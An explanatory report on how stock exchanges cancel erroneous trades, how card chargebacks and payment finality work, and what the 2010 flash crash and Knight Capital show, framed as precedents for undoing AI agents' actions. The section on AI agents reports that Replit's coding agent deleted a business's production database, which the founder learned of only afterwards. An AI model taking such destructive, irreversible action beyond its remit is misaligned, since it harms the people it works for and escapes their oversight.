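# Cancelling Erroneous Trades and Reversing Payments as Precedents for Undoing AI Agents' Actions

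## What does it take to undo a transaction?

A transaction is an exchange, such as a purchase of shares or a payment in a shop, and most systems that carry transactions offer some way to undo one that went wrong. Stock exchanges cancel trades made at clearly wrong prices. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard return disputed payments to cardholders through chargebacks. In 2016, most participants in Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers), adopted a rule change, known as a hard fork, that recovered money an attacker had drained from an investment fund called The DAO. All three have become useful precedents because people now delegate purchases, messages and file changes to AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software with little step-by-step human direction. Agents make mistakes, and the people who run them want to know which mistakes they can undo.

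The answer depends a good deal on how far a transaction has travelled when someone notices the problem.

### A share trade, from order to settlement

Suppose an investor in New York sends a broker an order on a Monday to buy 100 shares at $50 each, and the broker passes it to an exchange. The order is only an offer, which the investor can withdraw, until the exchange's computers match it with someone else's order to sell. This match, called execution, creates the trade. The investor now has a counterparty, the other side of the trade, who expects $5,000.

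Neither the money nor the shares have moved yet. *The Lifecycle of a Trade*, a guide from DTCC, the company that processes most US share trades, describes the next steps. The exchange sends the details to a DTCC subsidiary, the National Securities Clearing Corporation, which becomes the central counterparty between the two brokers. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from CPMI, an international committee of central banks, defines a central counterparty as an entity that becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. If the seller's broker collapses overnight, the clearing corporation still has to complete the trade.

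It also nets the day's business. A broker whose customers bought 1,000 shares in a company and sold 900 receives 100 shares in a single transfer. Netting reduces the value of the payments firms must exchange by an average of 98% a day, according to DTCC's *National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC)*. On Tuesday the brokers' banks move the net sums, and a central depository moves the net shares from one firm's account to another's. This exchange is called settlement. The standard was two business days after the trade until 28 May 2024, when it became one, according to *New “T+1” Settlement Cycle*, a bulletin from the SEC, the US securities regulator.

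An investor who regrets the purchase on Monday afternoon cannot call it off, because neither side can withdraw alone once the trade has been executed. The exchange can void the trade, or a regulator can if it was made off the exchanges, but only on narrow grounds. *11891. General*, a rule from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, defines a trade as "clearly erroneous" when there is an obvious error in a term such as the price, the number of shares or the identity of the security. Merely asserting that it mistyped an order may not be enough for a firm to get the trade voided. The rule does not cover trades that a hacker places through somebody else's account, because FINRA treats those as fraud.

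By Tuesday evening the money and the shares have changed hands. After that, the investor can usually only sell the shares at the market price, which leaves Monday's trade in place and may cost a good deal.

### A card payment, from checkout to statement

Suppose the same person buys a $200 coat online with a credit card. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013) traces such a payment through Mastercard's network. The shop's system sends the card details to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks that the card is valid and that the account is open and can cover the purchase, and returns its approval within seconds. The approval places a hold on $200 of the buyer's credit but moves no money.

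The shop stores an electronic record of each sale and sends the records in a batch, typically at least once a day, to its bank, called the acquirer. In clearing, Mastercard sorts the records by issuing bank and calculates what each bank owes or should receive. It then settles with each bank in one net sum. The buyer's bank drops the hold and posts the charge, and most merchants have their money within 24 hours of submitting the batch.

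If the shop discovers before then that it has no coats left, it can reverse the authorisation. The bank releases the hold, and the buyer never pays. Once the payment has settled, the shop can still give a refund, which is a new transaction in the opposite direction and requires the shop's agreement. A buyer who cannot get the shop to agree may ask the issuing bank for a chargeback. The bank files a dispute, the network routes it to the acquirer, and the merchant may contest it. If the buyer wins, Mastercard subtracts $200 from the acquirer's next net settlement and adds $200 to the issuer's.

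Cardholders have much longer to complain than share traders do. Under Visa's *updates and clarifications to dispute rule language*, a notice from the COVID-19 pandemic, they could dispute a charge for goods that never arrived because the merchant went bankrupt up to 120 days after the last date on which they expected delivery. A payment can therefore be reversed long after it settles. The shop may have the $200 in its account the next day and lose it four months later.

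### Finality and its uses

Finality is the point after which nobody can undo a transaction under the system's rules. CPMI describes final settlement as an irrevocable and unconditional transfer, and as a legally defined moment. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) require a clearing house to state in its rules when settlement becomes final. They also require it to set a point after which a participant may no longer revoke an unsettled instruction, so a firm can lose the right to back out before the money moves. Those who run financial markets want the point of finality to be exact partly because, when a firm goes bankrupt in the middle of the day, everyone who dealt with it needs to know quickly which transfers stand.

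The older reason is that whoever receives something wants to be able to pass it on. An English case about a stolen banknote was decided on this point. The essay *from contracts to money* (2006) reprints part of the case. In December 1756 William Finney sent a note for £21 10s. by post. A robber took it from the mail that night, and the next day an innkeeper named Miller accepted it in the ordinary course of business from a guest who looked like a gentleman. Finney asked the Bank of England to stop payment. When Miller came for his money, a clerk named Race refused to pay him or return the note, and Miller sued.

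Race's lawyer argued that a robber cannot pass on a right he never had, which was broadly the rule for stolen goods. The court ruled for Miller in 1758. Lord Mansfield's judgment held that people treat banknotes as cash and that trade "would be much incommoded by a contrary determination". An innkeeper cannot investigate the history of every note, and if he had to, he would stop taking them. Miller was protected because he had given full value in good faith and knew nothing of the theft. Mansfield said that collusion with the robber would have changed the result, and that a note for £1,000 might have been suspicious. The loss stayed with Finney, who was just as innocent and could only pursue the robber.

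Kahn and Roberds (2002) describe finality rules as a way of deciding in advance who will bear a loss when something goes wrong along a chain of payments. They treat the choice of how final to make a payment as a trade-off between the benefits of finality and the losses from mistaken or fraudulent transfers. Checks are among the less final forms of payment, and card payments are generally somewhat more final.

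Some practitioners doubt that any transaction is completely final. McKenzie's *Finality does not exist in payments* treats finality as a probability that depends on the payment system, the parties and the law. He gives the example of wire transfers, which most people think are irreversible. When a bank wires a large sum to the wrong account, an employee calls a counterpart at the receiving bank, they agree to return the money, and the sending bank promises in a short document to cover the receiving bank if the return later turns out to be improper. He also cites a 2016 transfer of about $70 million in bitcoin, part of which the US government recovered in 2022 although Bitcoin's own rules don't provide for that.

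Both examples are sound, but neither shows a right of reversal. The bank that misdirected the wire can ask for the money back, but the other bank can refuse. In the bitcoin case, the state acted from outside the system with powers no user has. It therefore still makes sense to ask when a transaction becomes final under a system's own rules, even though consent or a court can reverse its effects afterward.

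### Restoration, compensation and refusal

People use "undo" for two different operations. Restoration puts things back exactly as they were. For example, a writer who accidentally deletes three paragraphs can restore the text by reopening the version saved an hour earlier. Compensation is a second action or payment that offsets the first without erasing it. When a shop refunds a coat, the buyer gets the $200 back, but the charge and the refund both remain on the statement, the buyer has spent an afternoon returning the coat by post, and the shop may need to sell it at a discount. In other cases, somebody could reverse the transaction but refuses, as when a theatre keeps the money for a non-refundable ticket that it could easily refund.

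True restoration is less common than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a study of which software actions AI agents can reverse, lists three requirements. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever does the undoing must already have the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. A person working alone on a document meets all three. When a colleague had since worked on the same file, restoring the saved copy in the study's experiments returned the file to its starting condition but also erased the later, legitimate edits.

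A cancelled share trade does well on the first two of these requirements, since the exchange has complete records and the authority to act on them. It tends to fail the third, because everyone watching the market saw the price and some of them may have traded on it. A chargeback is designed to compensate rather than restore, by offsetting an entry in an earlier settlement with an entry in a later one.

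### Five questions for every reversal

The cases in the sections that follow come from very different systems, and the same five questions make them comparable.

1. What triggers a reversal? The trigger may be a defect in the transaction itself, such as an absurd price, or something that happened afterwards, such as a parcel that never came. A system that recognises only one kind of trigger leaves victims of the other kind without a remedy.

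2. Who decides? It may be an exchange official, a court, or the participants in a network acting together. In card disputes, McKenzie reports, an entry-level employee of the issuing bank makes almost all the decisions that matter, and banks with wealthy customers side with them more often. Two buyers with the same complaint can get different answers.

3. How long does the reversal window stay open? A long window helps people who discover a problem late. It also lengthens the time during which the recipient cannot safely treat the money as their own.

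4. Who bears the loss? Reversal moves a loss from one person to another and seldom abolishes it. After a successful chargeback the loss falls on the merchant, and if the merchant has gone out of business, Herbst-Murphy notes, the acquirer has to pay.

5. What happens to people who have already acted on the transaction? Suppose a faulty program sells 100 shares worth $50 each for $5 each, and the buyer resells them ten minutes later at $48. The buyer expects a profit of $4,300. If the exchange cancels the first trade and lets the second stand, the buyer has to deliver 100 shares without owning any, and buying them at $50 turns the profit into a loss of $200.

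### Why AI agents raise the question again

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent by its ability to plan and carry out interactions with the outside world, such as placing a phone call or shopping on a website. Its proposals include "rollbacks", tools to void or undo what an agent has done. Prevention alone looks weak because agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*), and users who get repeated approval requests stop reading what they approve. Often people can intervene only after the agent has acted. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, describes how Replit's coding agent deleted a business's production database in July 2025, which the founder learned only once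 the deletion was complete.

Agents also deal with one another, which makes reversal both more attractive and harder. One agent's mistaken order can trigger purchases by several others before a person reads the log. Whoever cancels the order must then settle the fifth question for all of those purchases too.

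## How do stock exchanges decide which trades to cancel?

US exchanges judge a suspect trade almost entirely by its price, and it hardly matters whether anyone made a mistake. An official calculates the percentage difference between that price and what the shares sold for just before, then compares it with a published threshold. The exchanges and FINRA adopted common thresholds in 2009 and early 2010. Since October 2022 they have applied them to far fewer trades, because automatic price limits now prevent most trades at extreme prices during the trading day.

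Each exchange has a rule for cancelling trades made on it, and FINRA has one for trades in the same shares that brokers arrange off the exchanges. The Texas Stock Exchange's notice *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026) describes its rule as harmonised with those of the other exchanges. FINRA's rule, *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, took effect in April 1990 and has been amended more than 30 times since.

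### From complaint to ruling

A member firm can ask an exchange to review a trade, or an exchange officer can start a review unprompted. At FINRA, only designated senior officers can start one, according to *Regulatory Notice 10-04* (2010). FINRA has since made one exception, allowing a firm to ask for a review if its own technical fault produced a trade outside the automatic price limits and it certifies that the fault was genuine.

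The officer first sets a reference price, normally the last sale reported anywhere in the US market immediately before the trade or trades under review. The officer may choose a different figure if the last sale is a poor guide, for instance because the company has just published important news or system faults have disturbed prices across the market. A trade is clearly erroneous if its price differs from the reference price by at least the following percentages.

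| Trades under review | 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | Outside those hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 stocks, reference price up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Fewer than 5 stocks, over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Fewer than 5 stocks, over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 stocks within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

The daytime column now applies only to a small group of trades, but the evening and early-morning column still applies in full.

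Suppose a stock last traded at $40, and at 6 p.m. an investor sells 1,000 shares at $36.50, which is 8.75% below that reference price. The threshold for a $40 stock outside normal hours is 10%, so the trade stands and the investor has given up $3,500. If the shares had sold for $36.00, the gap would have been exactly 10%, which meets the threshold, so the officer would void the trade. The buyer would lose a bargain worth $4,000 and the investor would get the shares back, so the investor would have been better off selling at the lower price.

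Any fixed threshold produces results like this near the line, and changing the threshold with the stock's price produces more of them. An after-hours sale at $46 stands if the stock last traded at $50.00, because the sale is 8% below that price and the threshold is 10%. If the stock last traded at $50.01, the threshold is 6% and the same sale is void.

When fewer than five stocks are involved, the officer has some discretion to depart from the numerical thresholds. The rule lists many circumstances to consider, including news about the company, a recent stock split, a system malfunction and the general state of the market. If the $40 company had announced at 5 p.m. that it had lost its largest customer, a sale at $34, 15% below the last price, might still be reasonable.

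That discretion disappears in larger events. Once 20 or more stocks are involved, FINRA and the exchanges agree on the period to review and use prices from one or more moments before the trouble began as the reference. They then cancel every trade at least 30% away from those prices. A seller of a $60 stock can therefore have a 6% error cancelled if it happens alone in the evening, but not a 25% error during a general disturbance. The rule's stated reason is that so many trades may be affected that the market needs immediate finality. The exchanges had also learned from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when they chose a 60% threshold only after the event. In September 2010 the SEC approved the uniform treatment of large events as a trial. The trial also reduced officials' freedom to depart from the published numbers.

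An officer should generally act within 30 minutes of learning of a trade, or by the start of trading the following day in extraordinary circumstances.

The officer can void the trade or let it stand, but cannot change its terms. FINRA officers could do so until 2010, when FINRA adopted the common thresholds. That power would have allowed them, for example, to replace a mistaken price with a plausible one and leave the sale in place.

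A firm that objects to a cancellation has 30 minutes from the notice to appeal in writing, and a FINRA committee generally rules the same day. The firm cannot appeal if FINRA made the ruling jointly with an exchange. No one can appeal a refusal to cancel, even a firm left with a disastrous sale. The FINRA rule contradicts itself on trades outside the automatic price limits, because its main paragraph rules out appeals and its supplementary note allows them.

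The rules also favor letting trades stand when exchanges disagree. FINRA generally cancels an off-exchange trade if an exchange has cancelled trades at about the same price and time. But if several exchanges had related trades and any of them let its trades stand, FINRA lets the off-exchange trade stand too. FINRA has a separate rule, with its own thresholds, for shares that no exchange lists, but it expects to use that rule rarely and leaves the parties to settle most disputes.

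### What a price test leaves out

FINRA's definition of a clearly erroneous trade includes mistakes about the quantity or identity of a security, but the thresholds measure only price. If a trader means to buy 1,000 shares, types 10,000, and gets the extra 9,000 at the going price, an officer has no price deviation to act on. The same is true if someone confuses two companies with similar names and buys the wrong one at a fair price. FINRA makes firms responsible for the orders they enter.

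The test also covers trades that nobody entered by mistake. Some investors place buy orders far below the market price, hoping a sudden fall will fill them. An officer may cancel the resulting trades even though the investors wanted them.

The rule does not cover trades from hacked accounts, however absurd their prices. An unauthorised trade can look identical to a mistaken one in the trading record, but the victim's remedy depends on which it was.

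In two situations, officers ignore the percentages and cancel trades regardless of price. The first is when an exchange halts trading in a stock but a technical fault stops the message from getting through. Every trade made during the halt is void. The second is when traders have fundamentally misunderstood the terms on which a company issued its shares and have valued them wrongly, possibly for days. An officer can treat all these trades as one event, but can cancel only those that have not reached their settlement date. By Wednesday, an officer can no longer cancel Monday's trades, even if the same misunderstanding caused Tuesday's.

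### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, the firm that suffered the largest losses in the history of this rule, erred mainly in the quantity it traded. Knight executed share orders for big brokers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, some of those orders triggered a known defect in the program that sent them to the exchanges. The program could no longer recognise when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes, it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Knight traded over 397 million shares and ended up with unwanted positions of several billion dollars, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013).

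The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in six, The Trade reported. In those six, it cancelled only the trades beyond a cut-off price. The most extreme case was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares had closed at $3.50 the day before and reached $14.76 that morning, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading on New York Stock Exchange* gives the cut-off for Wizzard as $4.68, so anyone who had sold its shares to Knight at $4.60 kept the money. The cut-off is exactly 30% above $3.60, which suggests that the exchange took $3.60 as its reference price and applied the threshold for events in 20 or more stocks.

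Every trade stood in the other 142 stocks. They included General Electric, Citigroup and Ford, companies too large for a flood of stray orders to move their prices by 30%. Knight had traded enormous amounts of stock by mistake, but mostly at unremarkable prices, so it had to sell the unwanted holdings for whatever the market would pay. That cost $440 million, or about $10 million a minute, as Popper (2012) calculated for the *New York Times*. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) gives a later figure of $461.1 million. Knight took a further charge of $143 million for the damage to its brand and competitive position.

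Mary Schapiro, who then chaired the SEC, called the event unacceptable but defended how the exchanges had handled it. In a statement reproduced in CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's bulletin, she said that clear rules had guided them on which trades they could cancel and had given the market certainty. Her defence seems fair, because the firms and investors who had dealt with Knight at ordinary prices had no reason to suspect an error, and many would have made further trades based on those deals before an official could rule. Cancelling all those trades would have spread Knight's loss among thousands of others and given firms less reason to test their software carefully. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million for lacking controls that would have stopped the orders.

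Knight's program followed fixed instructions and planned nothing, so it was not an AI agent in the sense used here. But it acted for its owner too fast for anyone to supervise, and it made thousands of trades that were individually normal but ruinous in total. Cancelling trades based on their individual prices helps very little in that situation.

### Price bands instead of cancellation

Some months after Knight's losses, the exchanges began to stop extreme trades before they happened. The system, called limit up-limit down, started in 2013 in response to the earlier flash crash. According to the LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the committee of exchanges and FINRA that runs the system, computers average a stock's trade prices over the past five minutes and set a band around that average. The band is normally 5% on either side for larger companies and 10% for most others,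 with wider bands for shares priced at $3 or less. If a large company's stock averages $25, it can trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

The band moves with the average, so the price can still adjust to a real change in value. If the best available bid reaches the top of the band, or the best offer reaches the bottom, the stock enters a "limit state". If nobody fills or withdraws the order within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states under this system, and 10,763 of them, about one in nine, led to a pause. That is an average of about 43 pauses per trading day.

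For nine years, the price bands and the cancellation thresholds were both in force but did not match. If a smaller company's shares traded at $60, the band would run from $54 to $66, so a sale at $57 could go through. But that price was 5% below $60, and the daytime threshold for cancelling a trade in a stock over $50 was 3%, so an exchange officer could still void the sale.

Traders had complained about this from the start. Two commenters on the original plan asked for a presumption that trades inside the bands would stand, and a subcommittee advising the SEC recommended much the same in 2016. The exchanges first wanted to see how the two mechanisms worked together. In 2019 they narrowed the bands around the opening and, for many smaller companies, the close of trading, when the bands had been widest.

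On 1 September 2022, the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) approved one exchange's proposal to let trades inside the bands stand during normal hours. The other exchanges and FINRA filed matching rules, and all of them took effect on 1 October. The SEC's stated reason was certainty. A firm that buys shares during a sudden fall usually wants to sell or hedge them, and it can't be sure it owns them while a review is pending.

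FINRA (2022) argued that the bands could protect investors even better than cancellation, because they stop bad trades from happening. This is clearly right for extreme prices. For smaller errors, however, whoever makes the mistake now bears the loss. The owner of the $60 stock who accidentally sells at $57 at noon once had a case for cancellation. Now the trade is final within the same second, and the owner is protected only from a price below $54.

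Exchange officers can still review daytime trades where the price bands were missing or meaningless. Some securities, such as warrants, have no bands at all, and opening auctions normally take place without them. Technical faults can also leave a stock temporarily without bands or let a trade happen outside them. Officers can also review trades made after the exchange has halted the stock.

The remaining exception covers trades within price bands that were correctly calculated from a wrong price. It applies to newly issued shares, shares of companies that have just reorganised their capital, and stocks that resume trading after a pause without an auction. In one FINRA example, a company whose shares closed at $5 merges every ten shares into one, so each new share should be worth $50. But the stock opens at $5, and the computers set a band from $4.50 to $5.50. Every trade inside it is priced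 about 90% too low. An officer can then set $50 as the reference price and cancel the trades that are too far from it. In another example, a company spins off a subsidiary worth $10 a share, and the new stock opens at $50 because buyers mistake it for the parent's.

### The New York opening of January 2023

Less than four months after the new rule took effect, the New York Stock Exchange had to use one of these exceptions on a large scale. The exchange normally starts the day with an auction in each stock, which matches overnight orders at a single price. That price also anchors the first band of the day. On 24 January 2023, the exchange began continuous trading in 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities without an auction.

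The exchange blamed a manual error in the configuration of its disaster recovery system, according to its statement in Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023). The SEC found that staff had left the backup system running alongside the main one, so the main system treated the auctions as if they had already happened, according to Markets Media's *SEC Fines NYSE $9m for Opening Auction Glitch* (2026). The exchange took nearly 90 minutes to understand the extent of the problem.

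Without an auction price, the first trade in each stock set the reference price for its band, and no band limited that first trade. Suppose a smaller company's shares had closed at $50 and a stray order at 9:30 matched at $42. The band would then run from $37.80 to $46.20, and buyers and sellers at $50 could not trade until the stock paused and reopened. Pauses followed in 84 stocks. For a short time, trades also went through before the bands reached the exchange.

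The exchange reviewed the trades on its own initiative. In its statement to Fox Business (2023), in *NYSE stock trading glitch was ‘manual’ error*, it relied on the exception for trades made before the bands arrived. It cancelled a trade only if it was made after 9:30 and before the bands arrived, and its price was further from the reference price than the band percentage for that stock. About 4,341 trades met both conditions, in 251 stocks, or roughly one in eleven of those that had missed their auction. The exchange cancelled most of these trades the same day and planned to finish the next day.

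The exchange marked about 1,369 other trades, made before the pauses in the 84 stocks, as aberrant in the public record. The mark didn't cancel them, but it kept them from counting toward the day's highest or lowest price. Cancellation alone would not have prevented this distortion, because abnormal prices from trades that stand can still skew the statistics people trade on.

Cancelling trades also left some investors with losses. An investor whose sale at a bad price fell just inside the percentage limit could not have it voided, and one who had hedged a trade that was later cancelled could lose money on the hedge. BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE gets wave of sell orders unleashing stock market chaos* explains that a separate exchange rule, Rule 18, lets a firm seek reimbursement when a malfunction of the exchange's own systems causes an incorrect execution or none. The exchange paid $5.77 million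 to firms that claimed losses, InvestmentNews' *SEC hits NYSE with $9M penalty over 2023 opening auction failure* (2026) reports. The SEC also imposed a $9 million civil penalty in March 2026, and its order found that the exchange had no written procedures for checking whether its opening auctions had taken place.

The two cases ended differently partly because of who was at fault. Knight's own program had failed, and its counterparties owed it nothing. In 2023 the exchange was at fault, and it could both cancel the trades and pay for some of the damage.

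### Trading through the night

The cancellation rules matter more at night, when there are fewer buyers and sellers and a single careless order can move a price a long way. Since 2025 the exchanges have been preparing to trade almost around the clock. In April 2026 the SEC approved Nasdaq's plan to trade 23 hours a day, five days a week. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) gives 6 December 2026 as the starting date for the major exchanges and describes the move as mostly a service to overseas investors.

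24X National Exchange tightened its checks on incoming orders in November 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Exchange Shields Traders from Wild Price Blunders in All Sessions* (2025). In every session, it now rejects orders priced more than 10%, 5% or 3% from the best current prices, depending on the stock's price. These are also the thresholds for cancelling daytime trades, but 24X applies them before a trade takes place.

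The overnight bands, which the SEC approved on 5 August 2026 in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), are more important. They apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. and, unlike the daytime bands, stay fixed. The exchange that lists a stock sets the lower limit 20% below the smaller of two prices, the official close and the last ordinary sale as of 7:45 p.m., and the upper limit 20% above the larger. For a stock that closes at $1 or more, each limit must be at least $3 from its reference price. Hitting a limit does not pause trading, although the listing exchange may halt a stock for the rest of the night.

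In the LULD Plan's proposed *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), the exchanges conceded that fixed bands could keep a price from reaching its proper level when news breaks overnight. They judged that the protection outweighed this drawback and expected the limits to affect only a minority of stocks. The bands end at 4 a.m. so that prices can respond freely to company announcements, many of which come out before the market opens. The arrangements are temporary, and the exchanges intend to study the first months of overnight trading and then propose something closer to the moving daytime bands.

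Until then, the mismatch that the 2022 order removed from the trading day remains at night. The cancellation rules still cover every trade outside normal hours, and Nasdaq told the SEC that it would rely on them in its night session (SEC, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment*, 2026). A stock that closes at $40 and is still at $40 at 7:45 p.m. may trade overnight anywhere between $32 and $48. If the last sale before midnight was also at $40, a buyer who then pays $36 is well within the limits, but an officer can still cancel the trade.

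## Which trades were cancelled after the 2010 flash crash, and with what effect?

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about twenty minutes. The exchanges and FINRA cancelled 20,761 trades, most of them at prices at least 60% away from where the security had traded just before the collapse. Officials chose that percentage after seeing the damage. Many thousands of sellers who had accepted prices 10% to 60% below the earlier level got nothing back. Some traders who had bought in the panic and quickly resold could also lose money, because the exchanges cancelled the purchase but left the sale in place.

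### Twenty minutes in May

Worries about European government debt had pushed prices down since the morning, and at about 2:40 p.m. the fall steepened. The main share indexes lost more than 5% in five minutes and regained as much within the next ten, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets.

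Berman (2010), an SEC official who had worked on the regulators' inquiry, told an industry conference in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large companies. At 2:32 p.m. a single large trader began to sell 75,000 of these contracts. Waiting buy orders had totalled about 100,000 contracts that morning, but they fell to about 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 some four minutes later. CME Group, which runs the market, then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price started to recover.

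Ordinary shares then went through their own crisis. Exchanges rely on market makers, firms that quote prices at which they will buy and sell. When prices began to move so fast, many of these firms pulled back. Exchange rules still required them to show a price on each side, so some posted "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. Market orders to sell, which take whatever price is available, used up the real bids and reached the stubs. Stop-loss orders may have made this worse, because each becomes a market order when the price falls to a level the investor has set.

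Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds. A Vanguard fund that tracks the whole US share market traded at about $57 at 2:00 and at 15 cents at 2:55, when the market was already well into its recovery. In the other direction, somebody paid almost $100,000 a share for Sotheby's, the auction house.

About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price all day. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 98% of shares traded changed hands within 10% of the 2:40 price, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the regulators' final report.

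### A threshold chosen after the close

The thresholds of 10%, 5% and 3% already applied that day, but only as minimums, and officials used their judgment above them. If errors affected several exchanges, officials could raise the percentage to reach a common result. They usually did this on a conference call, and each exchange could still decide for itself afterward. For the more common errors in one or a few securities, they typically settled on 10% to 20%.

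As the market closed on 6 May, officials from all the share exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices more than 60% away from the last sale at or before 2:40, according to the SEC. CME Group noted that Nasdaq announced it would cancel every trade more than 60% off the market. The next day, several options exchanges decided to cancel some of their own trades from the afternoon of 6 May.

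The cancellations also made the clearing corporation finish its end-of-day processing late, because it had to wait for the exchanges' trade data. Firms still met all their obligations to it on time on Friday morning.

### What the exchanges cancelled

The 20,761 cancelled trades came from 326 of the 7,878 securities that traded. Over the previous five weeks, the exchanges had cancelled an average of about 118 trades a day. The trades they cancelled for 6 May involved 5.6 million shares, which would have been worth $212.4 million at 2:40 prices. Sellers had sold almost 3.6 million of these shares at prices more than 90% below the 2:40 level, for about $558,000, or 16 cents a share.

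Of the cancelled trades, 7,416 were priced under five cents, which suggests that the buyers were market makers with stub quotes. Short sellers, who sell shares they have borrowed or don't own, made about 74% of these trades. A short seller who sells at one cent must later buy the shares back, perhaps at $30 once the price has recovered. The cancellations therefore protected many short sellers from losses, along with investors whose stop-loss orders had misfired.

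Exchange-traded funds made up 227 of the 326 securities. These funds hold a basket of assets, such as the shares in an index, and investors buy and sell shares in the fund itself. About 27% of all such funds had at least one trade cancelled. The CFTC and SEC considered several explanations, including selling by institutions that use funds to reduce their exposure to the market quickly, but settled on none. Trades in these funds are unusually good candidates for cancellation because anyone can add up the value of what a fund owns. The Vanguard fund could not have been worth 15 cents while the shares it held were trading fairly close to normal.

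The other securities were 89 stocks and 10 products similar to funds. Apple, Amazon and Costco were among the stocks, but the exchanges cancelled no trades in companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average.

The cancellations were very uneven across the exchanges. Nasdaq cancelled 12,306 trades, 59% of the total, although it had handled only about 28% of trades between 2:40 and 3:00. NYSE Arca, the electronic exchange that lists most funds, cancelled 4,903, and another 1,816 were off-exchange trades. BATS, an electronic exchange with about 16% of the trading, cancelled 1,094, possibly because it did not refresh stub quotes.

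The New York Stock Exchange cancelled no trades. After a large price move, it suspended automatic trading in a stock and let a human market maker look for buyers, sometimes for a minute or more. These pauses probably explain why no absurd trades took place there. Some argued that the pauses also diverted sell orders to other exchanges that had even fewer buyers. The regulators left that question open, but pointed out that nearly 83% of the affected securities did not trade on the New York Stock Exchange, so its pauses could not have affected them directly.

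The 60% standard does not explain every cancellation. Of the cancelled trades, 2,301 took place after 3:00, and about half of those were less than 60% away from the 2:40 price. Officials must have cancelled that half on other grounds, presumably the ordinary rules for isolated errors. The cancellations also helped some buyers, since 3,560 of the trades were above the 2:40 price.

### The trades that stood

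Sellers who got a bad but not absurd price had no remedy. The CFTC and SEC sorted the trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 by how far their prices were below the 2:40 price.

| Below the 2:40 p.m. price | Trades in all securities | Of which in exchange-traded funds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 63,890 | 13,607 |
| 20% to 30% | 12,923 | 3,714 |
| 30% to 40% | 6,112 | 2,041 |
| 40% to 50% | 2,519 | 1,151 |
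| 50% to 60% | 1,682 | 1,148 |
| More than 60% | 14,473 | 11,080 |

The exchanges let almost all of the trades in the first five rows stand. Those rows total 87,126 trades, of which 21,661 were in funds. The exchanges let about two fund trades stand at losses of 10% to 60% for every one they cancelled at a loss of more than 60%.

The same data include the money that changed hands, so the losses can be roughly estimated. The sellers in the first five rows received about $656 million. At 2:40 prices they would have received between $107 million and $210 million more. Part of that gap reflects a real fall in the market, since even a seller with perfect timing could not have got the 2:40 price ten minutes later. Even so, the losses from trades that stood were substantial compared with the $212.4 million of shares in the cancelled trades.

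The outcome for a seller could depend on a few cents. Suppose a stock last traded at $30 before 2:40, which put the cancellation threshold at $12. An investor who sold 1,000 shares at $12.10 received $12,100 for stock that had been worth $30,000 and permanently lost $17,900. Another investor, who sold 1,000 shares a second later at $11.90, got them back and lost nothing. A higher percentage threshold widens this gap, which was about $18 a share at 60% and would have been about $3 at 10%.

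There is still a good case for the 60% line. Relatively few trades took place near it, and of the 14,473 trades in the last row, 11,510 were more than 90% below the 2:40 price. The line therefore separated sales to stub quotes, which neither side had meant to make, fairly well from sales to buyers who had offered a genuine price. This fits the rules' reason for cancelling trades, which is that a wildly wrong price makes it unrealistic to think the two sides ever agreed on terms. A 20% line would have cancelled about 23,000 more of these trades, and a 10% line about 87,000 more. Many of the buyers in those additional trades were buying when a collapsing market needed buyers.

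### The trader left short

Suppose the $30 stock falls to $10, and a trader who thinks that price is far too low buys 1,000 shares for $10,000. The price recovers within minutes, and the trader sells the shares at $28, making an $18,000 profit. The trader apparently ends the day with no shares and no obligations.

After the close, the exchange cancels the purchase because $10 is 67% below the reference price, but lets the sale stand because $28 is only 7% below. The trader gets the $10,000 back but still owes the buyer 1,000 shares without having them. The trader is now short and loses money if the price rises. If the stock opens at $31 the next morning, replacing the shares costs $31,000, turning the $18,000 profit into a $3,000 loss.

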